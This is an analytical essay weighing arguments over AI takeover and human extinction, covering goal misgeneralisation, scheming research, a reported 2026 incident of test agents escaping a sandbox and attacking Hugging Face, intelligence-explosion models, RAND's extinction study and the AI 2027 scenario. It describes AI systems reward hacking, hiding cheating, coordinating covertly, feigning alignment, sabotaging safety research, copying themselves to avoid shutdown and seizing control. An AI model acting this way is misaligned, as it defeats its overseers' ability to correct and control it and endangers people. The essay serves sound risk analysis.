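Developers choose a model's training data and what to reward, and they discard or retrain models that behave badly, so a model's goals are not random. Nearly all randomly chosen goals would be useless to a customer, so any model that a company can sell has already been through strict selection.

In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicts that, for most settings of the reward function, trained systems will tend to seek power insofar as they optimize the reward function that developers trained them on. But a trained system might not optimize that function. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, which might be a habit of being helpful, a habit of flattering people, or a real attempt to get the highest score.

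There are some reasons to expect the result to be fairly good. Grace compares learning human values with learning what human faces look like. Image generators trained on many examples hardly ever leave out the nose, so an AI that learns values from many examples may also be unlikely to leave out one like boredom, whose absence could ruin the future. She also notes that a machine without long-term goals has little reason to take over the world. Similarly, a chess player who cares only about winning the current timed game should not spend that time raising money for better coaching.

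But developers have also seen training go wrong, in ways that were harmless because the systems were weak. An agent rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head so that it saw none. The reward had failed to capture what people wanted. Another agent, which had learned to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. It had done well enough in training, but had learned a goal that led it astray in a new setting.

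Thorstad, who retells these examples, accepts that some errors of this kind will escape detection. A system that slightly overvalued green tea would also be misaligned, but it would not kill anyone. He doubts that capable systems trained on most of human knowledge will make errors so large that they would accept human disempowerment in pursuit of their goals. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave the correct moral reasons.

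A large part of the original worry was that someone would have to write human values down as a formula, and the test is good evidence that this isn't necessary. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do, because companies train chatbots to give answers like that one. Thorstad himself observes that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to tell us. Grace also raises the possibility that a system could understand its situation and pretend to have the intended goals until it is free to pursue its own. If that can happen, a system that imitates us well could still have almost any goal.

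The fact that AI goals are not random could also increase the risk. Companies want agents that finish long and difficult jobs, so they reward persistence and getting round obstacles, which sometimes include people. Whether training on such jobs also makes agents seek control more generally is an empirical question that counting reward functions cannot settle.

### The analogy with evolution

Human evolution is a popular illustration of how training might fail. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more surviving descendants, but it produced people who like sex, sugar and the company of children, rather than people whose main aim is to have as many descendants as possible. These tastes led to more descendants in our ancestors' environment, but modern couples can use contraception to have sex without having children. By analogy, a company might reward a machine for helpfulness and end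 up with a machine whose goal is something that merely coincided with helpfulness in training.

The analogy does show that a process can select very hard for a result without producing a mind that aims at it, even if that mind understands the process. A biologist knows what natural selection favoured and still uses contraception. This is a problem for the argument that a model will act morally because it understands morality so well.

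The analogy with evolution is much weaker as a forecast, because training differs from evolution in ways that mostly help developers. Natural selection acts on genes, which affect the brain only indirectly, and it produces little more than one result per lifetime. Training adjusts the model's internal settings directly, often after every small batch of examples. A developer can also notice that a model has picked up the wrong goal and train it again, whereas no one was checking evolution's results. And a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing about what people value, while early humans had nothing equivalent to learn from.

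These advantages depend on developers being able to tell that something is wrong, which is harder if a model behaves well only when it is observed. The contraception example also overstates how far human goals have drifted from what natural selection favoured, since most people want children and there are eight billion of us. Human evolution is only one case, and people still mostly care about something close to what selection favoured, so it is weak evidence that machines will care about something terrible.

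### The charge of anthropomorphism

Many critics think premise 2 rests on treating machines as people. An opinion column on TechCentral.ie argues that AI cannot decide to wipe out humanity because it lacks a mind and so cannot decide anything. Some academic papers are open to this criticism. Several of the papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed link the loss of control to consciousness or sentience, and one describes AI developing motivations as it becomes aware of its "own mortality".

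The better versions of the argument do not require AI to be conscious or have feelings. Tarsney describes artificial agents, very roughly, as systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. "Goals" and "beliefs" can describe how a system works without implying that it feels anything. For example, a chess program protects its king without being afraid. The argument depends on whether a system keeps finding new ways to reach the same result when something blocks the old one, which an observer can check without knowing whether the system is conscious.

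The charge of anthropomorphism does apply to people who expect AI to resent its servitude or crave status, since those are human motives with a particular evolutionary history. It applies equally to people who fear a machine because it sounds angry and to optimists who trust one because it sounds considerate.

Even if we drop the human language, we still don't know how goal-directed real systems will be. Grace imagines a spectrum that runs from a thermostat, through one that also opens the windows, to one that builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. No physical machine can weigh every possible action, so every real system falls short of the far end. She thinks companies have reasons to stop well short of it, because a system that seizes every opportunity is hard to direct, and employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen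 ways. In 2022 she guessed that existing systems behaved more like large collections of reflexes. That guess fits current systems less well, now that companies give AI agents long tasks and let them work out the steps.

### Scheming and the Hugging Face incident

Researchers have studied whether current AI systems already *scheme*, meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue misaligned goals. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this work with attempts in the 1970s to teach human language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to their animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. They recommend that research on scheming avoid the same mistakes.

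This warning is fair, and it comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which takes AI risk seriously. A striking transcript shows that a model can behave in a certain way once, but not how often it does so or whether a small change to the instructions would stop it. Still, poor evidence that models scheme is no reason to conclude that they don't. People who doubted the signing apes could eventually be confident because others studied the animals more carefully, and scheming needs similarly careful study.

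A much larger case came a year after that critique, in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a supposedly secure test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to an essay in Breakthrough Journal, the agents communicated secretly through message boards, disobeyed their instructions, hacked into outside databases and hid their cheating.

This understandably alarmed people. Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, but they apparently treated access to other people's databases as a way to complete their tasks. They also cooperated without telling anyone. This looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale, with access as the instrumental goal.

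Critics blame the engineering. According to Breakthrough Journal, the agents had learned these tactics in training, where undetected cheating earned rewards and so taught them to cheat and cover it up. OpenAI then deliberately disabled the safeguards it uses in its commercial products and gave the agents impossible tasks and a virtually unlimited computing budget in a poorly secured environment. TechCentral.ie's columnist asks why there was no air gap, meaning a complete physical separation from other networks.

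Both readings can be true. Poor security explains how the agents were able to reach Hugging Face, but not why they tried to. The critics themselves attribute the attempt to training that rewarded the wrong behaviour, which the agents then applied in a new setting. People who worry about misalignment have been describing this mechanism for years. It is an engineering failure, but premise 2 is largely a prediction that engineers will fail in this way.

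The essay also calls the idea of misalignment incoherent. It argues that people call a model misaligned both when it obeys a request for a bioweapon and when it disobeys an instruction not to hack, and that humanity has no single will to align with. This has some merit as a complaint about loose usage, but it makes no difference here, because we don't need a theory of humanity's will to know that OpenAI did not want its agents to attack another company.

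The critics have a stronger case when they question how far one can extrapolate from the incident. The agents were cheating at the tasks in front of them, and nothing in the essay's account suggests that they wanted lasting control over people. In Thorstad's terms, the incident looks like goal pursuit but not catastrophic goal pursuit. The warning from Summerfield and colleagues also applies, because it is hard to infer an agent's motives from its behaviour, and this was a single event without a comparison group.

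Breakthrough Journal adds that every high-profile incident has involved models under test, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards. This is reassuring about today's products but is weaker evidence about goals, because a safeguard that blocks an action does not show whether the system would have attempted it without the safeguard.

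Repeating such tests with proper isolation, achievable tasks and no reward for cheating would give better evidence. The critics' reading would gain support if the agents stopped trying to get out, while continued attempts would be hard to explain by flaws in the sandbox. A fall in detected cheating would be ambiguous, however, because training that penalizes only detected cheating can also teach a model to hide it better.

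## Would it happen too fast to correct?

A company that catches its model cheating can retrain it, and can try again if the new version cheats too. According to premise 3, this will stop working with advanced AI, either because AI will improve too quickly for anyone to react or because the first serious failure will be permanent. These two claims need different evidence.

### The intelligence explosion

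The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for rapid AI progress in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. He gives a reason to think each machine could build a better successor, but doesn't say how much better it would be or how soon it would arrive. Suppose that the first doubling of AI capability takes 12 months and that each later doubling takes *k* times as long as the one before.

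| *k* | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for the first ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.6 months | 4½ years |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 89 months | 33 years |

With *k* at 0.8, infinitely many doublings would fit into 60 months, because 12 + 9.6 + 7.68 + … = 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60. Capability would be infinite after five years, so growth would have to hit some limit before then. With *k* at 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. With *k* at 1.25, machines still build better machines, but each doubling takes longer than the last and progress gradually slows toward a halt. Good's premise is true in all three cases, so the dispute is over the value of *k*.

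In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a case where *k* is 0.5. If AIs did all the work of making computers faster, each doubling of computer speed would make them work twice as fast, so the next doubling would take half as long. If the first doubling took two years, the whole series would take four.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) retells this example and explains why real AI progress is unlikely to follow it to the end. Each new generation of AI takes time to design, train and test. If that time cannot shrink towards zero, capability cannot become infinite by any particular date, no matter how large each improvement is.

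This is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose that the doublings take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on, with the *n*th taking 12/*n* months. The total time grows without limit, so capability never becomes infinite. Yet the first ten doublings would take only 35 months, compared with 54 when *k* is 0.8. Premise 3 depends on how much AI changes in the time that a company or a government needs to respond, and hardly at all on whether the curve has a mathematical singularity. A fixed generation time could even make correction harder, if each generation were a bigger jump than the last. Ord warns that larger jumps between releases would leave society without the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems.

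The model also needs a unit, since it is unclear what doubling intelligence would mean. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) points out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear if we measure intelligence on a logarithmic scale. Many recent models avoid this problem by tracking algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing power it takes to train an AI system to a given standard. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the computing power needed to train a model to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, halving about every nine months. Training GPT-2 more efficiently doesn't make it more dangerous, but efficiency matters to the argument because a company with more efficient models can run more of them as researchers on the same chips.

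### What determines *k*

Thorstad, whose objections to the power-seeking theorems came up under premise 2, is just as sceptical about rapid growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he denies that there is good evidence that rapid growth would follow.

His main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, continued from 1971 to 2014 only because companies added enough money and staff to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity. Diminishing returns like these raise *k*.

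AI research may also have something that pushes *k* down. A better drug does not produce more chemists, but a better AI system can produce more AI researchers. Ord sets out a standard equation from the economist Charles Jones that includes both effects:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology (algorithmic efficiency, in this case), L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers usually make less than twice as much progress. The exponent β is above 0 and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If machines do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, L rises in proportion to A, and the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β. In the doubling model, *k* is then 2^(β − λ).

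So the doublings speed up if the benefit of extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and slow down if it does not. For example, *k* is about 0.81 when λ is 0.7 and β is 0.4. With the two values swapped, it is about 1.23. Thorstad's examples are good evidence that β is above zero, but he acknowledges that many proponents already build this into their models. The examples do not show that β is larger than λ in AI research.

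His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If researchers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process can go at most ten times faster. In AI the slow part might be running experiments on scarce chips, or building the factories that make the chips. This is a strong objection to an explosion without limit. However, progress at ten times the current speed would fit a decade of AI development into one year, which could easily be too fast for a legislature to respond.

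Thorstad also observes that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. This is evidence against the assumption that doubling the hardware doubles the intelligence. But here too, how fast progress looks depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings are roughly logarithmic, so each 100-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about the same factor. A linear rise in rating is therefore a roughly exponential rise in those odds.

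The positive arguments for a low *k* are not strong either. The philosopher David Chalmers claims that increases in intelligence always bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that a relatively small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to the computer. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. Chalmers's argument also equates intelligence with skill at designing computers, although many people may have been cleverer than Turing but unable to do what he did.

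Past growth alone is a poor guide to future growth. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in 1960, fitted a curve to world population and found that it would become infinite in 2026. The actual population in 2026 is about eight billion. Growth slowed, as it generally does, but only after the population had risen from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. An intelligence explosion could also slow down, but AI could become much more capable before it did.

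### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (November 2025) wrote that no AI system had ever shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement, and that human researchers had come up with every major architectural advance since 2023. That is a fair point against anyone who thought an intelligence explosion had begun. As evidence of diminishing returns, he cited annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, which fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. This evidence is much weaker, because gains on any test have to shrink as scores approach 100 per cent.

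The research organization METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which has no built-in maximum. A model with a one-hour time horizon completes, half the time, tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put the doubling time at roughly four months.

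We would expect doubling times to shorten if *k* were below 1, but growth in staff and computing power could also explain it. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and that the supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. The doubling model holds those inputs fixed to isolate AI's contribution to its own progress, whereas an acceleration driven by investors' spending could end when they stop spending. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that range. In addition, a system that fails half the time still needs someone to check its work.

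The companies have more direct measures of how much AI contributes to their research. Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reports that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

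These figures, all collected by Cunningham and colleagues, point in the same direction but are hard to interpret. More code doesn't necessarily mean better research, and a hundredfold increase may have started from almost nothing. People are also poor judges of their own productivity. A 2025 METR study found that AI actually made software engineers less productive.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

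Cunningham and colleagues make the most careful attempt so far to turn such figures into something like an estimate of *k*. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the human workforce and the supply of chips stopped growing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

The answer depends on three numbers multiplied together:

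- how much algorithmic efficiency rises when research effort rises, which they put at about 1, because each has roughly tripled every year
- how much capability rises when efficiency rises, which they put at about 6.5
- how much research effort rises when capability rises, which nobody has measured well

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is more than 1, so the last number has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. That means each extra point on the index must make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

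The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was not clear that AI helped engineers at all. If staff have become four times as productive since then, productivity has risen by about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make 9 per cent too high as well. On these numbers *k* is still above 1, and AI is not yet improving itself fast enough to keep accelerating without outside help.

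However, the threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. The tripling of efficiency comes from a 2024 paper, and Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth a year. If we change only that number, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and a real fourfold gain would pass it. A twofold gain, the top of the range in METR's survey, is about 4 per cent per point and would fall short of both thresholds. To do much better, we would need figures that only the companies have, such as the share of their research budgets that goes on running AI models.

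The trend is more worrying than the current level, because each point on the index probably adds more to research now than it did a few years ago. The calculation also omits a slower feedback loop, in which better AI earns money that pays for more chips. However, algorithmic improvements may depend on ever larger training runs, so a shortage of chips could hold back even a brilliant AI researcher. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent prediction record, gave 8 per cent.

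An acceleration might also be narrow. The feedback loop requires AI to get better at AI research, not at medicine or politics, and AI research involves a lot of coding and optimization where a computer can quickly check the result. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They also expect short spurts, since some components have little room to improve. For example, a program that runs at half its maximum possible efficiency can at most double its speed. A narrow acceleration would be a poor way to take over an economy, but it could still be dangerous because hacking also takes software skill.

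### The speed of adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor think people worry too much about the speed of AI research. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, when people change how they work. Adoption is usually slow. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Electricity took nearly 40 years from Edison's first power station to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize their workers to benefit from it.

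Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say that this reasoning would hold even if AI learned to improve itself. In their view, the benefits and risks of AI appear when people deploy it, not when they develop it, and many of the limits on its power are external. For example, a model cannot remove a hospital's approval process by redesigning its own software.

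Narayanan and Kapoor contrast their view with *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. One of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, published predictions in 2021 about what AI would be like by 2026. They call his technical predictions "eerily accurate", but say his predictions about the effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which he has conceded. His record suggests that AI can improve as fast as predicted without its expected effects on society arriving on time.

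A defender of *AI 2027* can reply that an intelligence explosion needs only one adopter, the company that built the model, and does not have to wait for hospitals or law firms. OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests that AI companies adopt their own tools quickly. The attack on Hugging Face, by agents that OpenAI was still testing, is also hard to reconcile with the claim that risks come from deployment rather than development.

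Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that AI will transform most of the economy slowly. Slow adoption limits how much power people will give AI in the meantime. It offers much less protection against a system that takes power without permission, or against criminals and armies, who may adopt new tools faster than hospitals do.

### The claim that humanity gets only one try

Even slow progress could end in a failure that nobody can reverse. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence. Engineers can learn from the failures of weaker systems because people survive them. But if a system with the wrong goals takes permanent control, nobody will be able to build a better version. The methods therefore have to work the first time, on a kind of system that nobody has tested. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and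 colleagues, 2025) attributes similar claims to Bostrom and Ord.

Almost by definition, nobody gets a second try after an unrecoverable failure, so it matters how much people can learn beforehand. The Apollo astronauts also had to get their first Moon landing right, but they had rehearsed nearly every part of it on earlier flights. Rehearsals are less useful if the system can tell it is being tested and change its behavior, which is a real possibility with advanced AI. They still help, because developers can test many systems in many ways, and a system would have to disguise its behavior every time.

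The claim also assumes that the first system to try to take control will succeed. An AI system might overestimate its chances, as human rebels often do, or take a risk because it expected its developers to replace it soon. A failed attempt would serve as a warning. If capability rises gradually, there should be many systems that are capable enough to try but not to succeed. If it rises in large jumps, there might be none. So the one-try claim depends partly on speed, and it is much more convincing if *k* is low or if AI systems are good at hiding their intentions.

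### The checkpoints argument

Many critics think people would have plenty of chances to stop a dangerous AI system. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, call these chances checkpoints. AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and cables. Before it could do without us, someone would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and the supply chains that connect them. This would take a long time, partly because robots are improving more slowly than software, and people could intervene at every major step. Governments would also have to decide to give AI control of weapons of mass destruction. Until then, Richards and colleagues argue, a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity, much as we have reason to preserve the plants that make our oxygen.

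Richards and colleagues write that "data centers do not build themselves", and there is some evidence that people can stop them from being built. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. But stopping one project is much easier than stopping an industry, and a company can often build somewhere else.

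Swoboda and colleagues divide the checkpoints into those before and those after someone builds a superintelligence. They have little faith in the later ones, because a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, manipulate people and hack into weapons facilities without waiting for permission. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, once asked whether humans wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence would expect this and copy itself to many places beforehand.

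Some of this assumes what it needs to show. Being better than people at planning and persuasion does not guarantee success at any particular plan, and an AI that profits from trading would still be far from having a chip factory that runs without workers. But the argument from dependence also has a gap, because it shows that AI would need human labour, not that humans would be in charge. Miners and engineers already work for owners they have never met, and an AI system with enough money could pay them too. Dependence is therefore better protection against extinction than against loss of control, and that protection lasts only until AI no longer needs human labour.

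Swoboda and colleagues find the earlier checkpoint more promising. Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". This works only if people recognize that they are about to build something dangerous and everyone capable of building it agrees not to. Neither is certain. New models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict, and the methods for looking inside them can give plausible but misleading results. In 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause for six months, and none of the leading ones did.

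That refusal is weaker evidence than it seems. Outsiders asked for the pause before any AI system had done anything very alarming, and companies may respond differently after a serious incident of their own. Whether such an incident would come early enough again depends on *k*. With *k* at 1.25, the first five doublings take about 8 years and the next five take 25, which gives people more time to react. With *k* at 0.8, the first five take 40 months and the next five take only 13. Officials who watched the first five and planned a response at that pace would still be drafting it at the tenth. They would do better to decide in advance which test results would make them stop.

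## The step from losing control to extinction

Suppose the officials act too late and an AI system takes control permanently. Premise 4 is then true, but it doesn't follow that anyone has died. A conquered people can lose its independence and still survive for generations. Premise 5 is a separate claim, though people often treat evidence for premise 4 as if it proved both.

Showing that AI could disempower us requires explaining how it would gain lasting control over governments, armies and supplies. Mass death requires only a sufficiently destructive weapon or accident, and could happen without humans losing control to a machine, for example if a dictator used AI to design the weapon. Extinction is much harder to bring about. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments we live in, and leave any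 survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond to it in time.

Public discussion often ignores these differences. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that "doom" means literal extinction to some people and includes the collapse of civilization for others. Even careful bodies can blur the differences. In October 2026, a commission set up by the medical journal The Lancet concluded that nuclear war and malicious use of AI both have "extinction potential" this century. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes the commission's warning that famine after a nuclear war would affect every region of the world. That is a good reason to expect deaths everywhere, but some people in each region could still survive.

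### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

A team at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy, tested premise 5 in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, a scientist who worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team asked whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. One convincing scenario would refute this, so they looked for one by working out how AI might exploit nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change, and whether anyone would survive.

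They found that nuclear war would probably not be enough. Even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, they could not target everyone, would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and could not contaminate all the usable farmland. The report also says that strict safeguards prevent AI from causing a nuclear launch "at present". According to the Los Angeles Times article *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), the report warns that this could change if governments make AI part of the decision chain or if AI gains unauthorized access. That caveat affects the chance of a nuclear war, but the case against extinction rests mainly on how many people would survive one.

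The RAND team found engineered disease harder to dismiss as an extinction risk. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. The team thought a combination of diseases could probably come close to killing everyone, but AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, says the team could neither establish that engineered disease was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

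Deliberate climate change came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles, but the team concluded that enough of some much stronger greenhouse gases would leave nowhere on Earth for humans to live. The team calls this a true extinction threat but admits that it is unclear what AI would contribute. Anyone who tried it would need to manufacture the gases on a vast scale and hide the purpose from everyone else.

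In all three scenarios, Vermeer says, AI would need four things, and would fail without any one of them:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to get their help and avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it are gone

He considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. The study therefore supports the narrow claim that even a horrific catastrophe would probably leave survivors, but not the claim that AI cannot kill everyone. The report adds that survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next disaster, and that combining several methods would reduce what each had to achieve.

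The requirement that an AI aim to cause extinction is the most doubtful item on the list. It may well hold for the scenarios that RAND studied, but an AI could also destroy the conditions for human life while pursuing another goal. For example, it could cover the continents with factories and leave no farmland.

The Existential Risk Observatory objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that conquerors seldom kill all their subjects. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, it killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population, and the other nine million surrendered. The Observatory argues that an AI could likewise take control first and then, if that were its goal, kill everyone by any means and over any length of time.

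Isolated villages are much less of an obstacle to a ruler with centuries to find them than to a disease that has to arrive before the villagers close the road. Losing control to an AI would therefore make extermination far easier, but we would still need a reason to expect the AI to choose it. The German occupation of the Netherlands in the Second World War shows how much depends on what the rulers want. The occupiers murdered about three quarters of the country's Jews, whom they wanted dead. Most other Dutch people survived the war, though the occupiers also lost control after five years.

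### The ending of *AI 2027*

The "race" ending of *AI 2027* suggests that an AI in control might kill people to make room for itself. In the story, an American company, OpenBrain, finds signs that its model Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research. A Chinese rival is only two months behind, and a committee votes six to four to keep using the model. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the US government, and in 2028 both countries build zones full of robot factories to arm themselves against each other. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace and a shared successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves their goals instead of humanity's. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 runs out of room, kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

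In the story, the last plausible chance of human control comes in December 2027, so humans are disempowered for about two and a half years before the killing starts. During that time they have cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income.

AI 2027 argues for some of these steps. It doesn't assume that Agent-5 can talk anyone into anything, and it says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Agent-5 mostly encourages officials to do what they already want to do, which is beat China. To defend the speed of the robot build-up, AI 2027 points out that countries converted their factories very quickly in the Second World War, and that a car factory today needs less than a year to build cars weighing about as much as the factory itself. It infers that a robot economy might double in about a year, compared with about twenty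 years for today's economy. The car factory is only moderately good evidence, because it makes cars, not more car factories, and it buys most of its parts from other companies.

AI 2027 gives much less support for the step to extinction than for the loss of control. Its AI, Consensus-1, kills people because they are in the way, even though it already controls their governments and has had little trouble getting permission to build on their land. By 2035 it is turning trillions of tons of planetary material into satellites. Leaving people a few islands would take almost none of its resources, so it would spare them if it cared about them even slightly. It keeps scans of its victims' brains for study or possible revival, and breeds human-like creatures to approve of its work. It evidently has some use for human-like things, which counts against the reply that it doesn't care about people at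 all. The ending depends on an AI with goals close enough to ours to want imitation humans but not close enough to keep any real ones. That is possible, but AI 2027 gives little reason to expect it.

They also assume that the attack kills everyone. They cover the last survivors in half a sentence, although RAND found that reaching isolated people was the main difficulty. An AI with armies of drones and no organized opposition might be able to reach them. But in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that only one side in the story gets AI superpowers. If people had capable AI of their own, they could use it to defend themselves. He also says that killing everyone with disease is far from the "slam-dunk" it depicts.

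Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replies in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that in this ending humanity never works out how to make AI loyal. That is consistent with the story, but it requires premise 2 to hold for every system capable of defending us. The Chinese AI has a different developer and somewhat different goals, yet it still sides with the American AI against humans. *AI 2027* explains how the two systems could make an agreement they both trusted, but an AI that cared about some humans might prefer to make an agreement with them instead.

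### When AI would stop needing people

Richards and colleagues point out in their checkpoints argument that AI cannot yet run without human labour, so an AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* suggests that a real superintelligence would see that killing everyone was self-defeating. RAND's team agrees that the infrastructure AI now relies on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died.

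AI's dependence on people is a strong objection to the claim that it could cause human extinction in the near future. This dependence gives some protection even against an AI that doesn't understand it. Such an AI might kill a great many people, but the power stations would then fail and the AI would stop running, so the likely result would be mass death with some survivors.

Robots could take over the work, and the AI in *AI 2027* waits until they have. But judging by the scenario's own figures, much of the work would probably remain. Its factories produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. If that rate then doubled every six months, there would be about 70 million robots by the middle of 2030, or one for roughly every fifty people who now have jobs.

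To keep running without people, an AI would have to replace lithium miners, the engineers who repair chip-making machines, and workers in thousands of other jobs that hardly anyone outside their industry has heard of. It would not need to replace hairdressers or schoolteachers, and a robot that works all night could do the work of several people. But if robots were scarce, the AI would have a reason to keep some people alive to do the necessary work. Those people would have lost control of their lives, but they could still have children, so humanity could survive.

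### The fate of less intelligent species

Some people think that if we lost control of a machine more intelligent than us, it would probably wipe us out, because humans have wiped out many less intelligent species.

Richards and colleagues reply that intelligence does not decide these cases. They know of no species other than humans that has driven a less intelligent one to extinction. But plants are thought to have helped cause a mass extinction in the Late Devonian period by changing the atmosphere, and they probably killed off many animals more intelligent than they were. One species wipes out another by taking its resources, hunting it or ruining its environment, and Richards and colleagues argue that AI is currently doing none of these things.

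They are right that there is no general law here. But the example of the plants is only partly reassuring, because it shows that a species can destroy others without hostility or a plan if it changes the world enough. Proponents could drop the claim about intelligence and argue that AI might change the world on that scale. They would then need evidence about what AI would build, which the analogy cannot provide.

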